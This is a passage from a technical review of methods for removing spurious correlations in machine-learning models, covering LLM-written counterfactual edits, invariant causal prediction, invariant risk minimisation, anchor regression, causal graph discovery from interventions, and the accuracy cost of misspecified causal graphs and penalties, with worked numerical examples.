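Language models have made varied text edits much easier to produce. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) combines both ways of changing the data. It finds two-word phrases that are strongly associated with a label and has a language model write versions of the examples that keep the phrase but reverse the label. It mixes these with the original data by balanced sampling to limit forgetting. *CoBA* (2025) goes beyond minimal edits. A language model breaks a text into short statements of who did what, changes some of them, and writes a new text from the result. This can counter several biases at once, but a freer rewrite is also more likely to change something that matters.

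*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses edits to decide which patterns to balance. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each as a short program. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the label, and a second language model checks the result. If the edit shifts the classifier's prediction, the classifier was using the pattern. On a language-inference task, an older classifier, BERT, relied on nine of ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but neither classifier relied on it, so a strong association in the data does not prove that a model uses the pattern.

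The same programs then sort the training data into groups for balancing, without human labels for the attribute. On a dataset of toxic comments, retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% in the worst group. On language inference, the same procedure lowered BERT's in-distribution accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness.

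In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava note that an edit still cannot hold every other property of the text fixed. When several patterns occur in the same text, their edits remove those patterns together, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

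## Can data from several environments or from experiments replace the graph?

The penalties, weights and edits described so far all require someone to specify how the spurious feature and the label came to be associated. Sometimes nobody knows, but data are available from several hospitals, countries or years. If a feature's relationship with the label differs between them, a model that relies on the feature is likely to fail elsewhere. Several methods use these differences to find relationships that stay the same. They don't require anyone to draw the graph, but each still makes assumptions about its structure.

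### Testing every set of features

Invariant causal prediction starts from the fact that a label's relationship to its direct causes doesn't change when something else in the system does. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a procedure:

1. For every set of features, test whether the set predicts the label in the same way in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
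2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the features that belong to every set kept.

For example, suppose exposure to smoke causes lung damage, which causes coughing, and the task is to predict the damage. Damage equals exposure plus noise with variance 1, and coughing equals damage plus noise with variance 1. Two hospitals differ only in the variance of exposure, which is 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions come out like this:

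| Features used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | No |
| Exposure | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Coughing | Coefficient 0.67, error variance 0.67 | Coefficient 0.83, error variance 0.83 | No |
| Both | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

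Exposure is the only feature in both sets that pass, so the procedure returns exposure. The larger set has half the error, and the data from these two hospitals give no reason to reject it. But its coefficients would change in a third hospital where many patients coughed because of a cold.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every feature returned is a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95%, and when it passes, the intersection of the passing sets can't contain any other feature.

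This guarantee limits false causes, but the procedure can still miss real ones. With a single environment, the empty set passes and the procedure returns nothing. The same happens if the hospitals differ only in how much people cough for other reasons, because the distribution of damage is then the same in both. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure finds every direct cause if there is a separate intervention on each feature. A single extra environment is also enough if it randomly alters the noise in all the features at once. Neither result requires knowing which features an intervention changed.

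The procedure does assume that, in the graph, the change of environment does not act on the label directly, no unmeasured variable affects both the label and its measured causes, and the environment is not an effect of the label. The last assumption matters when researchers create environments by splitting a dataset. To look for causes of earning a bachelor's degree, Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 US school pupils by whether the pupil lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, which was settled before anyone earned a degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of features, 1,565 passed. Only two features, the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree, had effects distinguishable from zero.

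If an assumption fails, often no set passes and the procedure again returns nothing. A wrong set can also pass, but Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the returned features are still direct or indirect causes of the label, not its effects. They also extend the method to hidden confounders by requiring only that the errors have the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary regression then no longer finds the coefficients, and the time a brute-force search takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

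In simulations with 100 settings, the procedure kept its rate of false causes within 5%, while the other methods' rates reached 40% or more. Because the procedure is conservative, it also missed true causes. It was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

Peters and colleagues also tested their method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. They looked for pairs in which one gene affects another, then checked each pair against a held-out strain in which the supposed cause had been deleted. Six of the eight pairs were correct, compared with 9% for random guessing and at most two in eight for the other methods. When they relaxed a requirement on how well the model fitted, only nine of 21 pairs were correct. Few datasets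 contain experiments that allow such a check, and without them, *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes, an analyst can't easily tell whether to trust the output.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The number of sets to test doubles with each extra feature, and a set of pixels is not a meaningful candidate for a cause. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore learns its features from the raw input. Arjovsky and colleagues write the objective as

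minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> R<sub>e</sub>(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise R<sub>e</sub>(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e separately.

Here Φ turns an input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and R<sub>e</sub> is the average error in environment e. For squared error, the condition means that the average label for given feature values is the same in every environment.

This problem is hard to solve, because each candidate Φ requires finding the best w for every environment. In the practical version, Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

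Σ<sub>e</sub> [ R<sub>e</sub>(Φ) + λ (∂R<sub>e</sub>(w · Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

If scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

An example by Arjovsky and colleagues has the same form as exposure → damage → coughing. The variance of exposure and the variance of the noise in damage are both s, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The noise in coughing still has variance 1. For the predictor a × exposure + b × coughing, the derivative is zero when

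s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

Many combinations of a and b satisfy this for one value of s. To satisfy it for two values, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b is 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 means always predicting zero, which has a larger error, so IRM uses exposure alone. ERM on the pooled data would give coughing a coefficient of 0.94 and exposure 0.06. Invariant causal prediction would return no features, because the noise in the label differs between the environments and so no set of features passes its invariance test.

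Training for the worst environment would not help here. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the largest error over the training environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their errors. In this example, minimising any such average favours coughing.

IRM assumes that the average label, given the core features, is the same in every environment. When the features are the label's direct causes, this holds as long as no environment changes how they produce the label, although the label's noise may vary. In anti-causal data, the frequency of each label must usually stay the same too. Otherwise IRM would treat even a word such as "superb" as unstable, because how strongly it predicts a favourable review depends on how common such reviews are.

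The environments also have to differ in useful ways. Splitting one dataset at random produces environments with the same distribution, and splitting it on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious associations. Recording environments can also be expensive. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) do without recorded environments when the inputs are networks, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. They assume that the core part of a molecule varies less between environments than the rest, which would be false if a spurious part hardly varied.

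### Equal errors, and a dial for robustness

Risk extrapolation compares the sizes of the errors instead. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a version that penalises the variance of the errors across environments:

Σ<sub>e</sub> R<sub>e</sub>(f) + β Var<sub>e</sub>(R<sub>e</sub>(f))

This works best if the core features predict the label equally well everywhere, which they don't in the last example. There the error of the predictor a × exposure + b × coughing is

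s[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b².

The error is the same in both environments only if a = 0 and b = 1, so a strong penalty selects coughing alone. Coughing predicts the damage equally well in both environments, whereas exposure predicts it less well in the second. If the noise in the damage had been the same in both, exposure would also have had equal errors and incurred no penalty.

Anchor regression, which Bühlmann helped to develop, has a dial that runs from ordinary regression to full invariance. It treats the environment as a variable, called the anchor, and splits each prediction error into the part that the anchor explains and the remainder. It then minimises

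average(remainder²) + γ × average(anchor part²).

Suppose a feature X equals A + H and the label equals X + H. A is the anchor, which is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, and H is a hidden confounder with variance 1. The true effect of X on the label is 1. If the predictor is bX, its error is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H, so the quantity to minimise is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², which is smallest at b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ).

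| γ | Coefficient b | Error in training | Error if the anchor shifts ten times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 25.25 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 1.81 |
| No limit (full invariance) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a given γ, anchor regression finds the coefficient with the lowest worst-case error over all shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training, so γ = 9 covers shifts up to three times as large. A modeller who expects moderate changes need not give up accuracy to protect against extreme ones, which may be why anchor regression had the lowest average error in the bike-rental test.

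Anchor regression allows hidden confounders, but it assumes that relationships are linear and that new environments shift the variables in the same directions as the training environments did. It doesn't protect against shifts in other directions. If the environment affects the label directly, increasing the method's penalty no longer leads to the true causal effect, though it still protects against larger shifts of the same kind.

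### How many environments does invariant risk minimisation need?

In the coughing example, two environments were enough to rule out one spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many are needed in a general model of classification. In their model, each label has an average value for every hidden feature, and individual examples vary around that average. The averages for core features are the same in all environments, while those for spurious features differ. The classifier's input is some function of all the hidden features, and each environment supplies unlimited data.

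Suppose that this function is linear and that there are E training environments and d spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases:

- If E is greater than d, every non-trivial predictor that satisfies IRM's condition ignores the spurious features.
- If E is d or less, some predictor satisfies the condition, uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the best predictor that uses only core features. IRM will therefore prefer it.

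The second case arises because spurious features can vary individually while some combination of them stays stable. Suppose pictures have a grass score and a fence score, each with variance 1. In the first country, the grass score averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels, and the fence score averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the second country, the two scores swap averages. Their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, so it satisfies IRM's condition.

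The sum classifies 99.8% of pictures correctly, whereas a core feature that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with the same variance, classifies 84% correctly. In a third country, where both scores average −1 for cows and 1 for camels, the sum would classify only 8% correctly. If that country had been in the training data, no combination of the two scores would have passed.

Each environment removes one such combination, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious features than environments. Colored MNIST has two training environments and only one spurious feature, colour. This is consistent with IRM's good result on it, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a neural network.

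The original guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues also covers only linear representations with linear classifiers, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains. Arjovsky and colleagues say they tried to extend it to nonlinear models and could not.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail badly in the nonlinear case. They construct a predictor that uses only the core features when an input's spurious features look like those in one of the training environments, and otherwise uses all the features, as ERM does. On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one, because the share of training inputs that fall outside the familiar regions shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. With 100 spurious features and one choice of region size, their bound on this share is below four in a million. The IRM penalty depends on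 the square of the share, so it is close to zero.

In a new environment far from all the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the familiar regions, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious associations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor gets almost every case wrong. Penalising the variance of the errors does not prevent this. More environments help only if they come close to covering the full range of possible environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would then do about as well.

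The theorem shows that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but training may not find it, and on Colored MNIST training found a much better one. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, and suggest that in those problems only the core features could have had the same relationship with the label in both. Nobody can check this in advance for a new dataset, so a trained network's low penalty is weak evidence that it will predict well in an unfamiliar environment.

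### What observational data show about a graph

Another option is to learn the graph itself and then use it with the methods described earlier. With data from one environment, this usually works only in part. Suppose a dataset records the habitat, the animal and the background of each picture, and nobody knows how the arrows run. All three variables are associated, but the animal and the background become independent once we hold the habitat fixed. Three graphs fit these facts:

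| Graph | Effect of setting the habitat | Effect of setting the background |
|---|---|---|
| Animal ← habitat → background | Animal and background both change | Nothing else changes |
| Animal → habitat → background | Only the background changes | Nothing else changes |
| Background → habitat → animal | Only the animal changes | Habitat and animal both change |

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and no amount of observational data can separate them without further assumptions, such as a particular form of noise. The graph animal → habitat ← background is not in this class, because it makes the animal and the background independent until we hold the habitat fixed. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*: two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables,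 ignoring direction, and have the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other.

The choice of graph within a class can matter a great deal for prediction, because the background is a spurious feature in the first graph but an indirect cause of the animal in the third. Setting the habitat in an experiment distinguishes all three graphs, while setting the background can only confirm or rule out the third.

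### Hard, soft and unknown interventions

Researchers call do(x) interventions hard. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes but leaves the arrows into it in place, as when a campaign encourages people to exercise more. If there are no hidden confounders, hard and soft interventions can distinguish the same graphs.

*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) shows that hard interventions can reveal more when there are hidden confounders. Its example has the same structure as the earlier revision course example, except that unmeasured motivation affects marks and practice, rather than marks and enrolment. The question is whether the course also raises marks in some way other than through practice.

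If a school makes every student practise for exactly ten hours (a hard intervention), the course and the marks become independent unless there is a direct arrow between them. If the school only encourages practice (a soft intervention), the course still affects practice, so it remains associated with marks whether or not that arrow exists. Comparing students who practised equally doesn't help, because practice is a collider between the course and motivation. The soft intervention therefore cannot show whether there is a direct arrow. Zhou and colleagues note that soft interventions are more common in biology, where researchers rarely control a mechanism precisely, while hard ones are feasible in computer systems.

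Researchers sometimes know that an experiment changed something but not which variables it acted on. A drug, for example, may affect several brain regions. Chen and colleagues handle this by pooling all the data and adding a column for each experiment that marks the rows it produced. An algorithm then treats these columns as extra variables in the graph and allows no arrows into them. An arrow from an experiment's column to a variable means that the experiment acted on that variable. This reduces the problem to ordinary graph learning, but it requires assuming that whatever determined the choice of experiment doesn't also affect the variables.

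### How well current methods learn graphs

Chen and colleagues combine the extra columns with machine learning. Their algorithm samples graphs that fit the dataset reasonably well, simulates new data from each one, and trains classifiers on the simulated data to recognise links and colliders. It then applies the classifiers to the real dataset. They focus on discrete variables. On a standard collection of benchmark graphs, their method beat earlier ones at learning the graph and at finding the targets of the interventions.

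*MetaCaDI* (Ong, Chikahara and Iwata, 2025) addresses cases with very little data, such as a fault in a cloud computing system that engineers must diagnose while it is happening. It learns one graph from many earlier datasets and uses it to work out which variable a new intervention changed. It could do this from as few as three samples, when existing methods did no better than chance. The tests used synthetic data and simulated gene activity. The method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that someone has already grouped together the samples in which the same unknown variable was changed.

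Most graph-learning methods assume that the causal graph has no cycles. *SCOUT* (2026) allows cycles. In simulations with ten variables, it recovered the graph almost perfectly when given the intervention targets. It also identified unknown targets of hard interventions without error. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) reports tests on 60 simulated datasets with 10, 20 or 30 variables. Each dataset had 1,000 observational samples and 200 samples from each of five experiments, and the solver had a one-hour limit.

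These graphs are small compared with the thousands of genes in a cell, and results on larger systems are harder to judge. *PACER* (2026) uses large gene-perturbation datasets for which the complete true graph is unknown. Its evaluation on them measures how well a learned graph accounts for the effects of experiments, but can't measure the share of arrows that are wrong. Good predictions about experiments may be enough to remove a spurious feature, but only for the kinds of experiment tested.

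An automated system can also choose the experiments. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) trained a software agent in a simple grid world with keys, chests and food. Their system learned a graph from the agent's experience, then rewarded the agent for reaching situations that would contradict it. To test an arrow from one variable to another, it rewarded the agent for making the first as large and the second as small as possible. The resulting graphs were more accurate than those learned from random actions or from an agent that played for the game's own rewards. The variables, such as the number of keys, came from a function the researchers wrote by hand.

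### Recovering hidden variables from images

Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover both the hidden variables behind an image and the graph that connects them. Observational data are not enough for this, even with unlimited images. Suppose an object's size and brightness are independent, each with a normal distribution of variance 1. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and normal with variance 1. A network that recovered the sum and the difference would therefore fit the images just as well as one that recovered size and brightness.

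An experiment can distinguish between the two descriptions. If someone raises the variance of brightness to 4 and leaves size alone, the variances of the rescaled sum and difference both change to 2.5, and the sum and difference become correlated. Anyone who knows the experiment acted on a single variable can therefore reject the second description.

The number of experiments needed depends on what we assume. If the hidden variables affect each other linearly and the image is a linear function of them, one hard intervention on each hidden variable is enough, and in the worst case no variable can be skipped. Proofs that allow more general functions typically require two different hard interventions on each variable. A scene with ten hidden variables would need ten or twenty experiments, each acting on exactly one variable. Even then, the method does not determine the variables' order or scale,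 so a person still has to work out which one is the background.

*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) tests graph learning from pixels in controlled scenes, with tasks involving gears, springs and balances. In one comparison, the system recovered the true graph when given 1,800 or 3,600 additional records from interventions. Adding the same number of observations without interventions left six links without a direction. Choosing the interventions cleverly did not reduce the amount of data needed compared with intervening on each variable in turn.

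The system did worse on other tasks. On two of them, it scored 0.24 and 0.28 on a measure of how accurately it ranks possible arrows, where 1 is perfect. Researchers knew the graphs that generated these scenes and could intervene at will. With a collection of photographs or hospital scans, nobody can change one hidden variable at a time, and researchers usually have no true graph to check the answer against.

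## What happens to accuracy when the assumed graph is wrong?

Experiments that could determine the correct causal graph are rare, so most graphs used for prediction are based on someone's judgement. Some will be misspecified, meaning that they differ from the process that generated the data. How much a wrong graph reduces accuracy depends on the kind of error and on where people use the model.

### Kinds of error

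The assumed graph can have a missing, extra or reversed arrow, or it can omit a confounder. Penalty methods need only the type of each attribute, which the modeller can also get wrong.

The lung cancer example shows what the errors in arrows and confounders do. For a patient who is on aspirin and still has chest pain, the true chance of cancer was 70% in the first hospital and 31% in the second, which had the opposite prescribing policy. Graph surgery with the correct graph predicted 57% in both. A modeller who has data from the first hospital and the wrong graph would predict something else:

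| Error | What the modeller believes | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow | Chest pain is also reported differently in each hospital | 10% | Neither feature seems safe, so every patient gets the average cancer rate |
| Missing arrow | Every hospital has the same prescribing policy | 70% | Both features seem safe, so the modeller fits an ordinary model |
| Omitted confounder | Nothing links aspirin use to cancer except chest pain | 70% | Once aspirin use is held fixed, the policy seems irrelevant |
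| Reversed arrow | Chest pain causes cancer | 42% | The graph calls for the wrong formula |

The 10% estimate is uninformative, but it is the true average in both hospitals. The 70% estimate is right in the first hospital and far too high in the second, and the modeller could not discover this from the first hospital's data.

The reversed arrow turns the graph into the front-door graph, with pain as the mediator between aspirin and cancer. Among patients with pain, the cancer rate is 70% for those who take aspirin and 13% for those who don't. The front-door formula averages these two rates, weighted by how many of all patients take aspirin. Half do, so the formula gives 42% for anyone with pain, while the correct graph gives 57% with aspirin and 31% without. The formula's result also depends on the hospital, since data from the second one would give 37%.

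Leaving out a cause of the label can also break stability, even when the label's own mechanism never changes. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) explains that this happens because the mix of unrecorded causes that accompany the recorded ones may differ between environments.

Some mistakes about an attribute's type are harmless. If the core features cause the label, causal and selected attributes both require independence given the label. An attribute unrelated to the label satisfies that condition either way. In anti-causal data, Kaur and colleagues derive the same condition for causal, confounded and selected attributes. The harmful mistakes are therefore to confuse a confounded attribute with a causal or selected one when the core features cause the label, and to get the causal direction between the core features and the label wrong when the attribute is confounded.

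### Why an extra arrow usually does less damage

An arrow in a causal graph allows an effect but doesn't require one, so a graph with an extra arrow still allows the true process. Leaving out an arrow that belongs in the graph rules out the true process, because the graph then assumes that a real effect is zero.

The same asymmetry appears in d-separation. Adding an arrow can open a path between two variables but can never close one. If a graph's only errors are extra arrows, every independence a modeller reads off it is true, but the modeller finds fewer of them, and some effects that the data could have identified will seem unidentifiable. Removing a true arrow can add a false independence, and any penalty or formula built on it may be wrong. Reversing an arrow removes a true arrow and adds a false one, and omitting a confounder removes at least two true arrows.

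An extra arrow can still do harm if the modeller exempts every apparent cause of the label from the penalty. In the animal pictures, a false arrow from the background to the animal makes the background look like a cause of the label. The background would then be exempt, and the model could use it as freely as in ordinary training.

Two tests from 2026 corrupted graphs on purpose and measured the result. Neither concerns prediction accuracy, but both fit this account.

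Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, studied feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. Their method uses a causal graph to pass credit from a feature back to its causes. They simulated the activity of genes in developing cells and trained a network to predict how far each cell had developed. They then checked whether the method ranked the genes that drove the simulation above the rest. A score of 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. With the correct graph the score was 97.8. The table shows the scores after they corrupted a share of the arrows among the driving genes:

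| Corruption | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more damage than removing half of them. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows did little harm because the method fits a small model to each gene and its supposed causes. A false cause adds no information about the gene, so its fitted weight shrinks towards zero. A method that doesn't estimate the strength of the arrows would not have this protection.

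The location of the errors mattered too. The same corruptions among background genes, which play no part in development, left every score above 96. A modeller with limited time to check a graph should therefore start with the arrows near the label and the suspect attribute. An unrecorded confounder is harder to fix, because the method attributes its influence to the wrong feature, and fitting a more flexible model doesn't help.

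The second test, in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), estimated the effect of an action on an outcome when the two share a hidden cause. The data can only limit that effect to a range. The range is narrower if the data include an instrument, which is a variable that influences the action and can affect the outcome only through it. The simulated data had two instruments. With the correct graph, the effect was between 0.01 and 0.41, so the action helped. Adding a false arrow from one instrument to the outcome, which disqualifies it as an instrument, widened the range to −0.23 to 0.59. With false arrows from both, the range was −0.35 to 0.67.

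Both wider ranges contain the correct range. Because of the false arrows, the researchers could no longer tell whether the action helped or harmed, but they were not led to a false conclusion.

The experiments tested only extra arrows, but a missing arrow can bias an estimate. Suppose an instrument raises the share of people who take an action by 20 percentage points and the success rate by 10. If the action has the same effect on everyone and the instrument works only through it, the effect is 10/20 = 0.5. Now suppose that 6 of those 10 points came through a direct arrow from the instrument to success, which the modeller left out. The real effect is then 4/20 = 0.2. Collecting more data would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.2.

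### A penalty that forbids the best predictor

In the product reviews, balancing with the wrong graph created a new association between clarity and sentiment. A penalty chosen from the wrong graph can harm accuracy more directly.

Suppose the data are anti-causal and the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The core feature C matches the label 90% of the time, and the attribute Z matches it 80% of the time in training. The model takes both as input, and their errors are independent given the label. A predictor that always outputs C is 90% accurate, no matter how often Z matches the label.

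This predictor satisfies the correct penalty, which compares cases with the same label. When the label is 1, C is 1 in 90% of cases for either value of Z. But a modeller who thinks that the input causes the label and that Z and the label are confounded would choose the marginal penalty, which pushes the model to predict 1 equally often for both values of Z.

When Z is 1, the label is 1 in 80% of cases, so C is 1 in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them. When Z is 0, C is 1 in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Always answering with C therefore violates the marginal penalty. The table shows the four combinations, with one of the best predictors that satisfies it:

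| C | Z | Share of training data | Probability that the label is 1 | How often the penalised model answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 97.3% | 68% |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 69.2% | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 30.8% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 2.7% | 32% |

To satisfy the penalty in full, the model must close the 48-point gap between 74% and 26%. Each value of Z covers half the data, so the model has to change its answer in 24% of all cases. It can change 1s to 0s where Z is 1, which affects only the first row, or 0s to 1s where Z is 0, which affects only the last. In both rows C is right 97.3% of the time and the opposite answer 2.7%, so each change loses 0.946 correct answers on average. Accuracy therefore falls by 0.24 × 0.946, or 22.7 points, from 90% to 67.3%. The result is the same however the changes are split between the two rows.

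The model needs Z to do this. If it had only C, it could satisfy the penalty only by ignoring C and guessing, which scores 50%. With Z, it can pick out the cases where C and Z agree and give the wrong answer in about a third of them. The penalty was meant to stop the model from using Z, but here it makes the answers depend on Z. Ordinary training would have been more accurate, because C is the best guess in every row and Z affects only the model's confidence.

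If Z matches the label only 20% of the time in a new environment, C and Z agree in 26% of cases instead of 74%, so the model's prediction differs from C in only 8.4% of cases. When they agree in this environment, C is right 69.2% of the time, so each departure from C loses 0.385 correct answers on average. The model's accuracy is 86.8%, which is 3.2 points lower than following C would give. A developer who tested the model only in this environment would find it about 3 points below the best predictor and would miss a loss of nearly 23 points on the original distribution.

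A weaker penalty does proportionally less damage, so one that only halves the gap gives an accuracy of 78.6% in the training distribution. The damage increases with the strength of the association between Z and the label. If Z matched the label 90% of the time in training, the best model that satisfied the penalty would score 58.8%. The wrong penalty is therefore most harmful when the spurious association is strong, which is also when a modeller has the most reason to want a penalty.

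The opposite mistake, using the conditional penalty on confounded causal data, can reduce accuracy much less. In the invented product reviews from earlier, clarity raises the chance of a "helpful" label by 40 percentage points, and a positive tone is associated with another 30. If half the reviews are clear and half are positive, a predictor that uses only clarity scores 70%. The best predictor that satisfies the conditional penalty scores 69.7%. It predicts "helpful" for every clear positive review, 94% of the clear negative ones and 18% of the unclear positive ones, so it relies slightly on tone. If the 30 points were associated with a negative tone instead, this predictor would score 66.2%, while the clarity predictor would still score 70%.

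The marginal penalty is easier to estimate than the conditional penalty, so modellers may be tempted to use it even when they know that their data are anti-causal. In a batch of 100 cases from the example above, the marginal penalty compares two groups of about 50. The conditional penalty divides the batch by label and compares about 40 cases with about 10 within each label. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) warns that such small groups make the estimates volatile. It describes a weighted version of the marginal penalty, computed as if the label and the attribute were independent.

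In the example, the weights are 0.625 for cases where Z matches the label and 2.5 for the rest. After weighting, C is 1 in half the cases for either value of Z, so the penalty no longer rules out using C as the prediction. These are the same weights used for joint balancing, and they depend on the same assumption that the data are anti-causal.

### Mismatched penalties on text

Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty doesn't match the graph. They trained the language model BERT many times on each dataset, with either the marginal or the conditional penalty, at strengths from 0 to 128. They compared the models' accuracy and how much editing the attribute changed their predictions.

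Their first dataset had a known causal structure. They took Amazon clothing reviews and set the label to 1 for four or five stars and 0 otherwise. They set each review's attribute by coin toss and marked it by adding one of two suffixes to common words, as in the balancing experiment. They then resampled the reviews so that the attribute matched the label only 30% of the time. The data are anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one. Swapping the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual for every review, which ordinary text doesn't allow.

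With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffix changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, with little effect on in-distribution accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties could also make the predicted probabilities insensitive to the suffix, but they made in-distribution accuracy very low, for the same reason as in the worked example. A model that gives every review the same label never changes its prediction when the suffix is swapped, so a low rate of changed labels is informative only alongside accuracy.

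In a more natural test, the attribute was now the review's sentiment, and the researchers used the star rating as a stand-in for it. In the causal task, the model predicted whether a review had received many "helpful" votes. In the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which many boots, for example, lack. The researchers edited the reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives from a fixed list.

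In both tasks, reducing the discrepancy that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to these edits. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to them than it was with no penalty. This can happen because a model may have to use the attribute to equalise its answers, as in the worked example.

They also measured accuracy as the association between sentiment and label changed. In training, the label matched the sentiment 30% of the time. As this percentage rose, the accuracy of the model without a penalty fell steeply, and at 80% it was worse than guessing in the causal task. Models with the matching penalty lost the least accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on the training distribution.

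These results support the theory, but the researchers created the associations between the label and the attribute themselves. They did this in the anti-causal task by choosing which reviews to include, and in the causal task by setting a different threshold for "many" votes depending on the review's sentiment. They therefore knew why the associations existed, but people who collect real data often don't.

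The third dataset, MNLI, contains an unintended association between negation words and contradiction. Each pair of sentences has a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The task is anti-causal because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it.

Veitch and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether they contained a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty, the correct one here, greatly raised worst-group accuracy and only slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

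### Mismatched penalties on images

Kaur and colleagues varied the penalty within a single method. Their main test used small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories. In the two training environments, the lighting went along with the category in 90% and 95% of pictures. In the test environment there was no association. The category determined the lighting, so lighting is a causal attribute in their scheme and the penalty should hold the category fixed. It should also hold the environment fixed, because each environment contained different toys. The table gives accuracy in the test environment:

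| What the penalty held fixed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Category and environment (correct) | 85.4% |
| Category only | 79.7% |
| Environment only | 76.2% |
| Nothing | 72.7% |
| No penalty (ordinary training) | 65.5% |

Using a wrong penalty instead of the right one lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points, but every wrong penalty was still better than none. The model from ordinary training probably relied heavily on the lighting, so even a badly chosen penalty removed some of that reliance. In the worked example, however, ordinary training already gave the best answer in every row, so the penalty could only make the results worse.

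Failing to hold the environment fixed lowered accuracy only slightly on a version of Colored MNIST, from 70.4% to 69.7%. Holding it fixed was unnecessary because the digits in each environment came from the same distribution, so the two different graphs led to nearly the same model.

Raising the weight of the wrong penalty, which held only the environment fixed, reduced accuracy on the toys to below 40%. With the correct penalty, accuracy stayed about the same as the weight rose from 1 to 100. A sharp drop in accuracy could alert a developer to a wrong graph, but it isn't a reliable sign, since the correct penalty also caused one on MNLI when it was strong enough.

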